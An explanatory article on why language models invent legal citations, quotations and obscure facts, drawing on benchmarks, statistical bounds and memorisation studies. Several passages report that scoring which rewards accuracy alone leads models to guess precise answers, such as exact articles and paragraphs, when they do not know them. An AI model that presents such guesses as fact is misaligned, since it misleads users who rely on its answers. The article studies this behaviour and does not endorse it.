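# How fabrication risk in language models grows with requested specificity and source rarity

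## What do specificity, rarity and fabrication mean, and how are they measured?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes invent facts, court cases, scholarly references and quotations that read much like true answers. The wider problem is commonly called hallucination, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Fabrication is a narrower term for a specific statement, citation or quotation that a model presents as fact but matches nothing real. There are reasons to expect more fabrication when a request demands a very precise answer, and when the subject is obscure.

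Specificity is how precise an answer a request calls for. For example, a user might ask which Chinese law governs property that spouses hold jointly. The answer is the Civil Code, one of the most heavily used laws in the country. The user could then ask for increasingly specific details: the article, which is Article 1062, the relevant paragraph of that article, and the paragraph's exact words.

Rarity is how seldom a fact or source appears in a model's training text. China's 2023 law on the ecological protection of the Qinghai-Tibet Plateau is presumably rarer than the Civil Code at every level of specificity, since far fewer people have reason to quote it. *CLaw* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well models recall China's 306 national statutes, includes a request for the original text of this law's Article 1 as a sample question. A model could guess the law's name from its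 subject, and could probably guess that Article 1 states the law's purpose, since statutes often open that way. Guessing is much less help with the exact words, or with the number of an article in the middle.

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large amount of text. It stores what it retains in billions of numerical parameters, not in a searchable archive. To answer a question, it computes how likely each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is, picks one, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete. It produces an article number the same way as any other word, and no step checks the number against the legal code. Random variation in which token is picked doesn't fully explain false answers. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), a study of what models know about American court cases, found that false answers were common even with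 the randomness switched off.

Answering from training alone is called closed-book answering. With retrieval, a search system first fetches documents and gives them to the model. *GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German public law, separates the two. In one task, the model must reproduce the text of a named provision from memory. In another, it writes a full legal opinion, with and without statutes supplied. A wrong paragraph in a closed-book test reflects what the model failed to retain. With retrieval, the same mistake may come from a bad search or from misreading the right page.

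### Four outcomes

Replies to a request for a legal citation fall into four groups:

- **Correct:** the provision exists and supports the claim.
- **Wrong but real:** the provision exists and deals with something else. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a classification of legal errors by AI systems, has the example of a model citing Article 1062, the rule on joint marital property, for joint marital debts.
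- **Fabricated:** there is no such provision, as with "Article 1300" of a Civil Code that stops at 1260.
- **Abstention:** the model declines, or says that it does not know.

Anyone who looks up Article 1300 will discover the problem at once, whereas a wrong but real article gives itself away only to someone who reads it. The two also occur at very different rates. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models produced 5,140 numbered citations. Of these 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real norm that did not support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to a norm that does not exist. A headline of "47% wrong" and a headline of "1.6% invented" would both be accurate. (An automated grader did the sorting. A legal team agreed with it in 91% of cases, but on a flag that lumps wrong and invented citations together, so the split between them is less certain than the total.)

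Many studies do not separate fabrication from other errors. Dahl and colleagues count every answer that fails to match the record as a hallucination, whether the model named a real but incorrect judge or made up a quotation. The distinction is also unclear for plain facts such as birthdays, since a wrong birthday is still a real date. Tests of general knowledge therefore tend to report a single error rate, which is best read as an upper limit on the fabrication rate.

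Proving that a source does not exist requires a complete catalogue, and catalogues are probably least complete for obscure sources. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese legal research reports, describes a report that relied on a "Public Data Management Regulation". The title looks official, but the checking system could not match it to any statute, regulation or judicial interpretation. The failed search is good evidence that the regulation was invented, but not proof. If checkers count every failed search as a fabrication, they will overstate how often obscure sources are fabricated. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai law, guards against this by excluding any citation that cannot be confirmed or ruled out using its collection of statutes.

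### Two ways of computing a fabrication rate

The numbers in this table are invented. Each row covers 100 questions.

| | Correct | Wrong but real | Fabricated | Abstained | Fabricated, share of all questions | Fabricated, share of attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, asked for articles | 30 | 12 | 8 | 50 | 8% | 16% |
| Model B, asked for articles | 30 | 30 | 40 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
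| Model A, asked for paragraphs | 6 | 6 | 8 | 80 | 8% | 40% |

Models A and B are equally accurate on articles, but B fabricates five times as often because A abstains on half the questions. Real models differ in much the same way. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports two small open models that both score 38.8% but have hallucination rates of 30.0% and 58.7%.

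The bottom row matters more for the question of specificity. When the request moves from articles to paragraphs, Model A's fabrication rate stays at 8% of all questions but rises from 16% to 40% of attempted answers. Asking for greater detail therefore didn't increase how many invented citations reach users, but it made any answer the model did give much more likely to be fabricated.

The rate over all questions equals the rate over attempted answers multiplied by coverage, the share of questions that the model attempts. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) writes W for wrong answers, C for correct ones and N for all questions, so the first rate is W/N and the second is W/(C+W). The same relationship holds for fabricated answers: in the bottom row, 40% of attempted answers times 20% coverage gives 8% of all questions. Şenol tested a prompting method that has models assess their own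 knowledge before answering. Averaged over eleven models, wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9% of all questions, about a third. Among attempted questions, the error rate fell from 13.1% to 10.3%, about a fifth, and the rest of the improvement came from answering fewer questions.

A third widely used denominator, which can be mistaken for either of these, is the number of questions the model did not get right, abstentions included. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a closed-book test of 6,000 questions from professional fields, divides wrong answers by this number to get a hallucination rate. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both had 39% accuracy, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%, but their wrong answers made up about 39% and 49% of all questions. The gap between the two measures grows as models improve. On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience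 v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of questions correctly and has a net score (correct minus incorrect) of 67, which implies wrong answers to about 12% of all questions. Dividing that by the 21% it did not get right gives a hallucination rate above 50%.

### Substitutes for rarity

Few developers publish their training text, so researchers can rarely count how often a fact appeared in it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) worked with models whose training text is public. For each quiz question, they counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer. If the question was where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This count is a rough measure. When they read one matched document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question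 and another 27% had something relevant. But the rankings of questions by document count correlated at 0.87 or higher across five large text collections, so a count in public text is probably a fair guide for a model whose training text is unpublished.

Counting how often something appears in training text is also much harder than looking up its Wikipedia page views, which is much of the reason that *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) adopted page views and others followed. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) compared page views with true counts in 7.4 trillion tokens of training text. The rank correlation was about 0.76 across 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products, but about 0.10 among the rarest of them. The sample came from the two extremes of the frequency range, which raises the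 overall correlation and lowers the correlation within each extreme. Even allowing for this, page views can separate the famous from the obscure but do little to rank the obscure.

A more serious problem with using page views to study precise details is that they measure interest in the subject, not how often the fact appears in text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that models are unusually bad at the founding years of municipalities. A town may appear often in text about weather, sport and transport, while its founding date appears only in one section of its Wikipedia page. Consistent with this, *LMEnt* (2025) found that the number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer tracks accuracy better than the subject's page views do. Specificity and rarity are therefore not fully separate causes. For example, the second paragraph of an article in a famous legal code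 may be rarer in training text than the name of an obscure statute.

Citation counts are the natural measure of rarity for scholarly papers and for law. Zubaer and colleagues, for example, drew half of their 200 provisions from those that German courts cite most. But a citation usually repeats a source's title or section number and seldom its text, so a high count is much better evidence that a model knows the source's name than that it knows the wording.

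For case law, the rank of the court is an easy proxy for a case's rarity, with the US Supreme Court at the top and the federal district courts at the bottom. But rank can also affect how hard the question is. Dahl and colleagues asked models which court had decided a case and supplied the citation, which reveals the court's level. That leaves one possible answer for the Supreme Court, 13 for the courts of appeals and 94 for the district courts. Rank also misses differences within a level. Among the appeals courts, the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, reputedly the most influential. To distinguish between Supreme Court cases, Dahl and colleagues needed a finer measure, each case's centrality in the network of citations between cases.

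### Why accuracy must fall as detail is added

Xu and colleagues use nested scores, in which a paragraph counts as right only if the article is also right, and a subparagraph only if both are. Paragraph accuracy therefore cannot exceed article accuracy, whatever the model or body of law. If a model places 60 of 100 provisions in the right article and 20 in the right paragraph, the drop is weaker evidence than it looks that the model fails because of the added detail.

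The informative figure is the share of answers with the right article that also give the right paragraph, here 20 out of 60, or one third. It should be compared with the result of guessing, since a model that picks paragraphs at random would do just as well if each article has three. The articles a model gets right are also probably the better known ones, so the figure may overstate how well it would do on the rest.

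Measured fabrication can also rise simply because a checker examines the same citations in more detail. Across 33 models answering from memory, *NitiBench+* found 16,209 citations to laws that are not in the Thai statute book, and another 3,606 to real laws that lack the cited section. A checker that looked only at the names of laws would have passed all 3,606. Similarly, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) includes wrong page numbers and inexact quotations among its types of legal citation error, which are possible only when a citation gives a page number or quotation.

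Loose definitions of fabrication can include ordinary errors. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for checking scholarly references, describes hallucinated citations as entirely fabricated and distinct from such errors. However, its formal rule labels a reference fake if the title, authors, identifier, venue or year fails a yes-or-no check. The rule tolerates some variation in names and dates, but a real paper cited with the wrong journal can still be classed with papers that don't exist. Checking more fields can only increase the number of references labelled fake.

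We can't tell from these accuracy figures how often the model fabricated. For each of the 40 provisions in the example with the right article but the wrong paragraph, the model may have named another real paragraph, invented one, or declined to give a paragraph at all. Only inventing a paragraph is fabrication. Xu and colleagues did not measure abstention, but they noticed that o1, the weakest model on their test, often replied that it could not give the answer, which partly explains its low score.

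## Why would a language model invent rare or precise details?

A model that lacks a detail often produces a plausible one instead of declining to answer. This happens partly because of pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word. Pretraining produces a base model, which developers then turn into an assistant through further training, called post-training. There are mathematical reasons to expect a base model to state falsehoods about rarely mentioned facts, even if all its training text was true. Post-training could remove this tendency, but the usual way of scoring models gives developers a reason to leave some of it in.

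### What facts seen once show about facts never seen

Suppose someone collects 1,000 statements of people's birthdays from newspapers and websites. Einstein appears many times, but 200 of the statements are about people who appear only once. How likely is the next statement to be about someone not yet in the collection?

If 200 of 1,000 statements are the only ones about their subjects, the chance that the next statement will be about a new subject is roughly 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If you remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that none of the other 999 shares its subject. The next statement is in almost the same position as the removed one, so its chance of having a new subject is also about 20%. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass.

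Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied this estimate to language models. If 20% of the birthday statements that people write concern birthdays absent from the training text, then about 20% of the birthday statements from a model that imitates people's writing well should also concern absent birthdays. Nearly all of those statements will be false, because no rule connects a name to a date and the model can't work the birthdays out. They also give the example of posts about who ate what for lunch, where and when. If half of these posts occur only once, about half of the ones a model generates should be false.

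In its simplest form, their result holds with at least 99% probability and reads:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, each of which contains at most one fact. The last two terms are usually tiny, because falsehoods vastly outnumber facts and training collections are very large. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Similarly, a language model is calibrated in this sense if the statements it generates with a given probability occur, on average, with that probability in real text.

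Facts the model saw once matter because their number indicates how many facts it never saw at all. The bound would hold even if the model perfectly remembered every fact it saw once.

### Why generating is harder than judging

OpenAI's 2025 paper, by the same two researchers and two colleagues, derives the birthday result from the more general principle that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the argument.

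Imagine a test in which half of the items are true statements, drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Write V for the set of valid statements, E for the set of plausible errors, and |V| and |E| for their sizes. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if its probability of generating that statement is above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem is:

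share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × (share of test items misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof deals separately with the two ways of failing the test:

- **Accepting a falsehood.** The model generates this falsehood with a probability above 1/|E|, but the falsehood makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the test error.
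- **Rejecting a true statement.** A calibrated model gives the statements below the threshold the same total probability as they have in real text. But each true statement down there can take up at most 1/|E| of that probability, so all of them together take up at most |V|/|E|. The rest must go to falsehoods.

The term δ, a weak measure of miscalibration, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in real text. If a model can do no better than a coin toss on the test and the other terms are small, the theorem implies that nearly everything it generates of that kind is false.

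For facts with no pattern, the theorem leads to a bound in terms of the singleton rate. This is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer in the training data, divided by N, the number of training examples. With at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. Suppose that the singleton rate is 20%, the training data has 100 million birthday examples, and δ is zero. The second term subtracts 0.5 percentage points and the third subtracts 1.5, so the model must be wrong at least 18.0% of the time. With 10 billion examples the minimum is 19.3%, but with 1 million it is only 7.7%. The bound therefore approaches the rule of thumb in both papers, that a 20% singleton rate means at least 20% hallucination, when the collection is very large.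 A companion result shows that the bound is close to the best possible, since with 100 million examples some calibrated model gets no more than 20.1% wrong.

These rates are averages over questions, weighted by how often each comes up in the training data, so a question about Einstein counts for much more than one about an unknown clerk. A guess about a person whose birthday never appeared will be wrong 364 times out of 365, so someone who asks mainly about obscure people should expect an error rate well above the average. Nearly every country's capital, by contrast, appears many times in training text. The singleton rate for capitals is therefore about zero, so the bound allows an error rate near zero. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong.

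### What the argument assumes

The bound applies to arbitrary facts, where each answer is random and can't be predicted from the others. Birthdays fit this description well, but legal details fit it only in part because statutes follow drafting conventions that a model can learn. The argument still covers legal details that can't be predicted from those conventions.

The bound also counts false statements of every kind, so it does not give a rate of fabrication in the narrow sense.

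The counting argument doesn't explain why models invent scholarly references, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala point out that even papers nobody cites usually appear on the author's CV and in several indexes, so few references should be singletons. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that a model with a finite number of parameters must compress what it learns, and that the errors fall mostly on details that don't compress, such as dates, numerical constants and the attributes of rare things. Statutes are probably more like references than birthdays in this respect, because official and private websites reproduce them in full. Imperfect storage is therefore likely to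 matter more for statutes than absence from the training data.

The remaining assumption is that the base model is calibrated. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration. If a model could improve its predictions by scaling up or down the probability of everything above the threshold, further training would make that change, so δ should end up small. Post-training has no such effect. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

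A model can avoid the bound by abstaining, but it then loses calibration. A program could answer questions from a fixed table and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never state a falsehood, but it would imitate human writing badly because it would say "I don't know" far more often than people do in print. Adding more "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. A base model learns to say it about as often as the writers did, and the writers knew facts that the model has not learned. People who start to write down a birthday generally know it, and a sentence that begins by stating a fact seldom ends with the writer admitting ignorance. Post-training can change how often a model declines to answer, so OpenAI rejects the view that hallucinations are inevitable.

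### Would a larger collection of text solve the problem?

If models fabricate because they never saw the relevant facts, one remedy would be to train on so much text that few facts remain unseen. One version of Kalai and Vempala's bound does not rule this out, because it contains an error term that grows with the size of the training collection, and beyond a certain size the bound guarantees nothing. They could remove the term only by also assuming that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency.

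Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, remove it without that assumption. They use a simpler quantity they call innovation, which is the total probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training text. If the training text is entirely true, every hallucination is an innovation. Nearly every innovation is also a hallucination if true statements are rare among the unseen ones. Suppose that at most K statements are true, that |U| statements never appeared in training, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Each unseen statement then has at most a K/|U| chance of being true. If that ratio is one in a million, then with at least 99% probability, at least 99.99% of the innovation falls on false statements.

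This result does not depend on the size of the training collection. More text may reduce how often a model produces statements it has never seen, but it doesn't make the ones it still produces more likely to be true. This adds to the earlier work, but it doesn't show that more data cannot help. To translate their result back into missing mass, Das and Srivastava have to divide by K + 1, where K is the number of true statements, so the guaranteed minimum is close to zero in any realistic case.

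The result also depends on a strong assumption, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A model that has learned to add will write many sums it never read, and nearly all of them will be correct. The result is therefore most relevant to details that no pattern predicts, such as page numbers. The paper's experiments don't settle how far it extends to current systems. They used very simple models, which choose each word from the few words before it, trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The judges assessed whether each output could be a review, not whether it was true.

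### How often must a model see a fact?

The argument so far would apply even to a model that perfectly remembered everything it had read. Real models have imperfect memory, which helps explain why they are less accurate on rarer facts, even among facts that appear in the training text.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) observed this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They continued training partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model with public training data, while adding passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They added some passages once and others ten times, 100 training steps apart, either in identical form or reworded each time. After each step, they measured the probability that the model gave to the missing words in sentences based on the passage.

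Each exposure immediately raised the fact's probability, but each doubling of the time since the last exposure then removed about the same share of the original gain. If the next exposure comes soon enough, its gain adds to what is left of the earlier gains, and eventually the fact becomes likely enough for the model to produce it. If exposures are too far apart, each gain is gone before the next exposure. Chang and colleagues use the term "learnability threshold" for the longest interval between exposures that still allows learning.

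If they are right, there is no fixed number of exposures that a model needs. Ten mentions close together might be enough where ten spread across all of training are not. Training for longer on the same mix of text would not help, because the mentions would be just as far apart. However, the researchers extrapolated this threshold by extending their curves to the point where none of the gain would remain, and they expect the true interval to differ between kinds of fact. Their models were also small, with one billion and seven billion parameters. The larger one gained more from each exposure. *FictionalQA* (2025), reviewing earlier studies, similarly reports that larger models can memorise text verbatim after fewer repetitions.

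Later experiments also found forgetting, although it can be hard to see. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a study of OLMo 2 in which researchers planted single copies of documents at different points in a training run. When they followed the trace of a copy over time, they found that later training had overwritten most of it. The early documents were still about as detectable as the late ones at the end of the run, because the adjustments to the model's parameters got smaller as training went on, so the late documents had left a weaker trace to begin with.

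A language model can forget a text even after heavy repetition in training. In *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built for studying memorisation, researchers inserted some passages into the training data 256 times. Memorisation rose during the insertions, peaked when they ended, and then declined. Models given the passages only early in training retained them less well than models given them late.

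#### Exact wording

A model can learn what a provision is about from commentaries, news reports and summaries that each word it differently. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, rewording the passage each time almost closed the gap between how well the model learned the original sentences and paraphrases of them. Reciting a provision is harder because it depends on seeing the same wording repeatedly.

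The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports that memorisation rises more than proportionally with the number of copies, and that models seldom memorise text with few duplicates. It also cites a comparison in which models trained on unfiltered text produced ten times as much memorised material as models trained on text without duplicates. Developers usually remove duplicates before training, so text with many copies online, such as a statute, may be much less common in the training data.

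Near-copies of a passage are a poor substitute for exact ones. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026), researchers trained small models on passages that had eight close relatives in the training data, then tested how well they could detect the addition of one exact copy. They scored 0.83 when the relatives ended differently from the passage. When the relatives were identical to it, they scored 0.74, which is not far below, so even a ninth exact copy added to the model's memory. This test detects whether a passage leaves a trace in the model, which is easier to pass than a test of whether the model can recite it.

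The amount of source text in the request also matters. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that models reproduce more memorised text when the prompt contains more of the surrounding context. The first half of a provision gives a model much more to continue from than a request for "the text of Article 1062", which supplies only a number. A model that has learned the provision's content but not its wording can still write a fluent paragraph in statutory style, which is a fabrication if the model presents it as a quotation.

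### Why precision is hard even in a famous source

Rarity also operates inside a single document. Writing about China's Civil Code names the Code constantly, gives a particular article less often, and gives a paragraph number less often still. This is an inference from how people write about law, and only a count could show how steep the decline is. There are exceptions, such as Article 6(1)(f) of the EU's data protection regulation, which lawyers cite so often that the paragraph and letter have become part of the name. (The parts of a scholarly reference differ in a similar way, since people repeat a title more often than a page range.)

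The effect on accuracy follows from the rule for combining probabilities. The chance of getting everything right is the chance of the right law, times the chance of the right article given the right law, times the chance of the right paragraph given both. With invented but plausible figures:

| Part of the citation | Chance it is right, given the parts before it | Chance that everything so far is right |
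|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Article | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Paragraph | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Out of 100 full citations, 38 are entirely right, 5 name the wrong law, 19 name the right law but the wrong article, and 38 get only the paragraph wrong. Most of the mistaken citations therefore have the right law and article, which probably makes them more convincing. Rarity lowers the chance of being right at each step. For an obscure law, with chances of 0.7 for the law, 0.4 for the article and 0.4 for the paragraph, only about 11 citations in 100 would be entirely right.

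A model asked for an exact quotation has to get many more words right in a row. If it has a 99% chance of getting each word right, given the words before it, it will reproduce a 50-word paragraph without a mistake 61% of the time. At 95% per word, the chance falls to 8%.

Some researchers go further and blame hallucination on word-by-word writing itself, because a model can begin a sentence that has no true ending. For example, "As stated in Article 1062, paragraph" almost has to continue with a number. Kalai and Vempala reply that the word-by-word probabilities multiply to the probability of the whole text, so predicting words is statistically the same as predicting documents. They accept that the difference may matter in practice, because a real model has limited computation for looking ahead. Either way, the sequence of predictions shows where accuracy is lost, but it doesn't establish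 why any one prediction is unreliable.

A mistake is less likely to be a fabrication when more of the plausible wrong answers are real. If an article has three paragraphs, a model that guesses a number from one to three will always name a real paragraph. Article numbers in a long code are similar, which may be why nearly all the wrong citations in the Colombian test pointed to real norms. Quotations differ because a plausible provision can be worded in many ways and only one of them is in the statute, so a substantially wrong quotation will usually match nothing. Greater specificity should therefore raise the error rate in general, but it should raise the fabrication rate much more when the extra detail is a name or a string of words than when it is a small number.

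### Why models answer anyway

Post-training can teach models to admit what they don't know, and to some extent it does. OpenAI argues that so much guessing survives because most tests reward it. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", even a wild guess has a better expected score than declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks in the paper's review gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit. Such scoring is why o4-mini could narrowly beat the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA accuracy despite giving many more wrong answers.

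Such scoring favours precise guesses. A model asked for a date might earn the point by guessing "September 30", but has no chance of earning it with "sometime in autumn". Similarly, a grader who wants a paragraph number may give no credit to a model that names the right article but expresses uncertainty about the paragraph.

The remedy in the paper is to penalise mistakes and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, for some t between 0 and 1. A model with a probability p of being right can expect to score:

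p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering raises the expected score when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > t(1 − p), which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right is above t. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2 points for the threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.) Artificial Analysis uses a net score with a penalty of 1 point, so guessing raises the expected score on its test whenever the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

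The next table applies this to the citation example. It treats the law, the article and the paragraph as three separate questions and shows the expected score for answering each.

| The question asks for | Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| The law and article | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.04 | −1.40 |
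| The law, article and paragraph | 0.38 | 0.38 | −0.24 | −1.48 | −5.20 |

Citing the specific paragraph of a law improves a model's expected score only when mistakes aren't penalized. If the penalty for a mistake is 9, the model should name the law and give no more detail.

Kalai and colleagues tested how the scoring method affects whether a simple safeguard looks worthwhile, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its two answers were inconsistent. This reduced both wrong and right answers in all four models. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer judging by accuracy alone would have rejected the safeguard for all four models, even though counting errors would have favored adopting it in every case.

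This shows that accuracy scores favor guessing over caution, but not how much of today's guessing they have caused. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. When the researchers put the scoring rule in the question, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by declining every question.

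## Do models fabricate more about rarer subjects?

General-knowledge tests since 2022 have repeatedly shown that language models are less accurate about rare subjects than about famous ones. It is harder to establish whether they also fabricate more, because the first large studies counted correct answers and treated both refusals and fabrications as failures. Later work suggests that some models fabricate when asked about an obscure subject, while others say less.

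### The first measurements

Kandpal and colleagues tested BLOOM, a family of open models, on trivia questions and grouped the questions by how many training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer. The largest model (176 billion parameters) correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. The pattern also held for a second family of models and a second set of questions.

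Questions about rare facts are not harder to understand or to answer from a page, so that kind of difficulty does not explain why models do worst on them. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest documents.

The researchers also tested directly whether having fewer relevant documents causes worse answers. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large web collection. They picked 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of any of these questions, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few to begin with, so the deletion made little difference there. The deletion removed about 30% of the collection, which made the second model slightly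 worse in general, but a general decline would not have been concentrated in the questions that had many documents.

None of this measures fabrication, since the scoring recorded only whether an answer was correct. Each prompt also began with four solved examples, which probably encouraged the models to answer every time.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The questions cover 16 kinds of fact, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. The strongest of the ten models tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 35% of all the questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 whose subjects had the fewest Wikipedia page views.

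The effect of popularity depended on whether the answer could be guessed. Accuracy rose with page views for questions about directors, but models did well on questions about a subject's country regardless of page views. A name often gives away the country, so the 19% probably includes some lucky guesses. Counting only wrong answers misses these guesses and therefore understates how often a model answers without knowing.

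*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) came closer to measuring fabrication because it let models write freely. Three systems each wrote biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, spread across five levels of rarity and four regions of the world. Annotators split the biographies into single-fact statements and checked them against English Wikipedia. For ChatGPT, the share of supported statements fell from 80% to 16% as the people became rarer.

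ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 statements on average. If its biographies of the rarest people were of average length, each had about 29 statements that Wikipedia did not support. The score leaves out the 14% of requests that ChatGPT declined.

An unsupported statement may still be true, because Wikipedia omits many facts about obscure people. The researchers searched the wider web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported statements about rare people and found support for three. If that share held for all of them, accuracy for the rarest group would be about 24% instead of 16%. The sample is small, but it suggests that gaps in Wikipedia explain only a little of the decline. Some of the remaining statements will be real facts with errors, such as the wrong year for a real award, and the study did not count these separately from invented events.

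Accuracy also fell as each biography went on. The opening statements tend to cover nationality and profession, which many sources repeat, and later ones cover details that fewer sources mention. Early mistakes also lead to further mistakes, so rarity explains only part of this decline.

### Results for current models

The most widely used tests of obscure facts give a single score with no breakdown by rarity. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA. The question writers looked for questions that earlier models got wrong, which favours obscure facts but does not grade them by rarity.

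Scores on such tests have risen. Without web browsing, GPT-4o answered 44% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 52% wrongly, while gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly and 40% wrongly, according to Wizwand's compilation of published results, *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*. The rise from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis' test is larger and more recent.

A rise in accuracy doesn't show whether a model refuses or fabricates when it still can't answer a question. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page describes a version of the test that deliberately removes this distinction. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has told models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for mistakes. Refusals then fell from an average of 15% of questions to under 1%. This makes the scores a better measure of knowledge, but models now give false answers to almost every question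 they can't answer, including those they would otherwise have refused.

Several studies from 2026 still find that models do worse on rare subjects than on popular ones. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B using the rarity levels from the biography study and again found substantially lower precision for rare people. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) scored longer texts about subjects at three levels of popularity. GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on the popular subjects and between 0.50 and 0.63 on the rare ones. The smaller Llama and Qwen models scored about twice as high on popular subjects as on rare ones.

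*Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) provides the most informative comparison because it measures both how much a model generates and how much of that is right. Giordano and Razniewski asked models to list as many facts as they could about a subject, then compared the lists with the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. Precision is the share of the model's statements that these sources support, and recall is the share of the sources' facts that the model listed. They measured popularity by the number of Wikidata statements about the subject.

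| Model | Precision, most popular | Precision, least popular | Recall, most popular | Recall, least popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 76% | 39% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63% | 51% | 36% | 26% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54% | 51% | 8% | 8% |

GPT-5.4's answers included far fewer of the available facts about less popular subjects, but the claims they did include were almost as reliable. DeepSeek V3.2's answers became both less complete and less reliable. Llama 4 Scout's results hardly changed, but only because they were poor at every level of popularity.

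For GPT-5.4, a rarer subject may bring fewer false statements per request, because the answer is shorter and about equally reliable. The ChatGPT biographies suggested the opposite in 2023. Part of the difference comes from the prompt, which told models that a less popular subject might have only five or ten facts and that they should return an empty list for a subject they did not know. A user who simply asks for a biography gives no such instructions.

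The precision figures also overstate the number of false statements. The same check confirmed only 64% of facts extracted from the reference sources themselves, largely because the search missed the relevant passage or the extracted facts were poor. Across 20 models in the main experiment, the sources contradicted 11.5% of statements and left another 24.2% undecided. The comparison between popular and rare subjects is therefore more useful than any single percentage.

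*LLMPEDIA* (2026) had three families of models write an encyclopedia of about 1.3 million articles from memory. After checking a sample claim by claim, it concluded that the models' main failure was leaving things out rather than getting them wrong. This supports the view that models often omit what they don't know when they can choose what to write about. But a model asked for a particular date or article number must either give one or decline.

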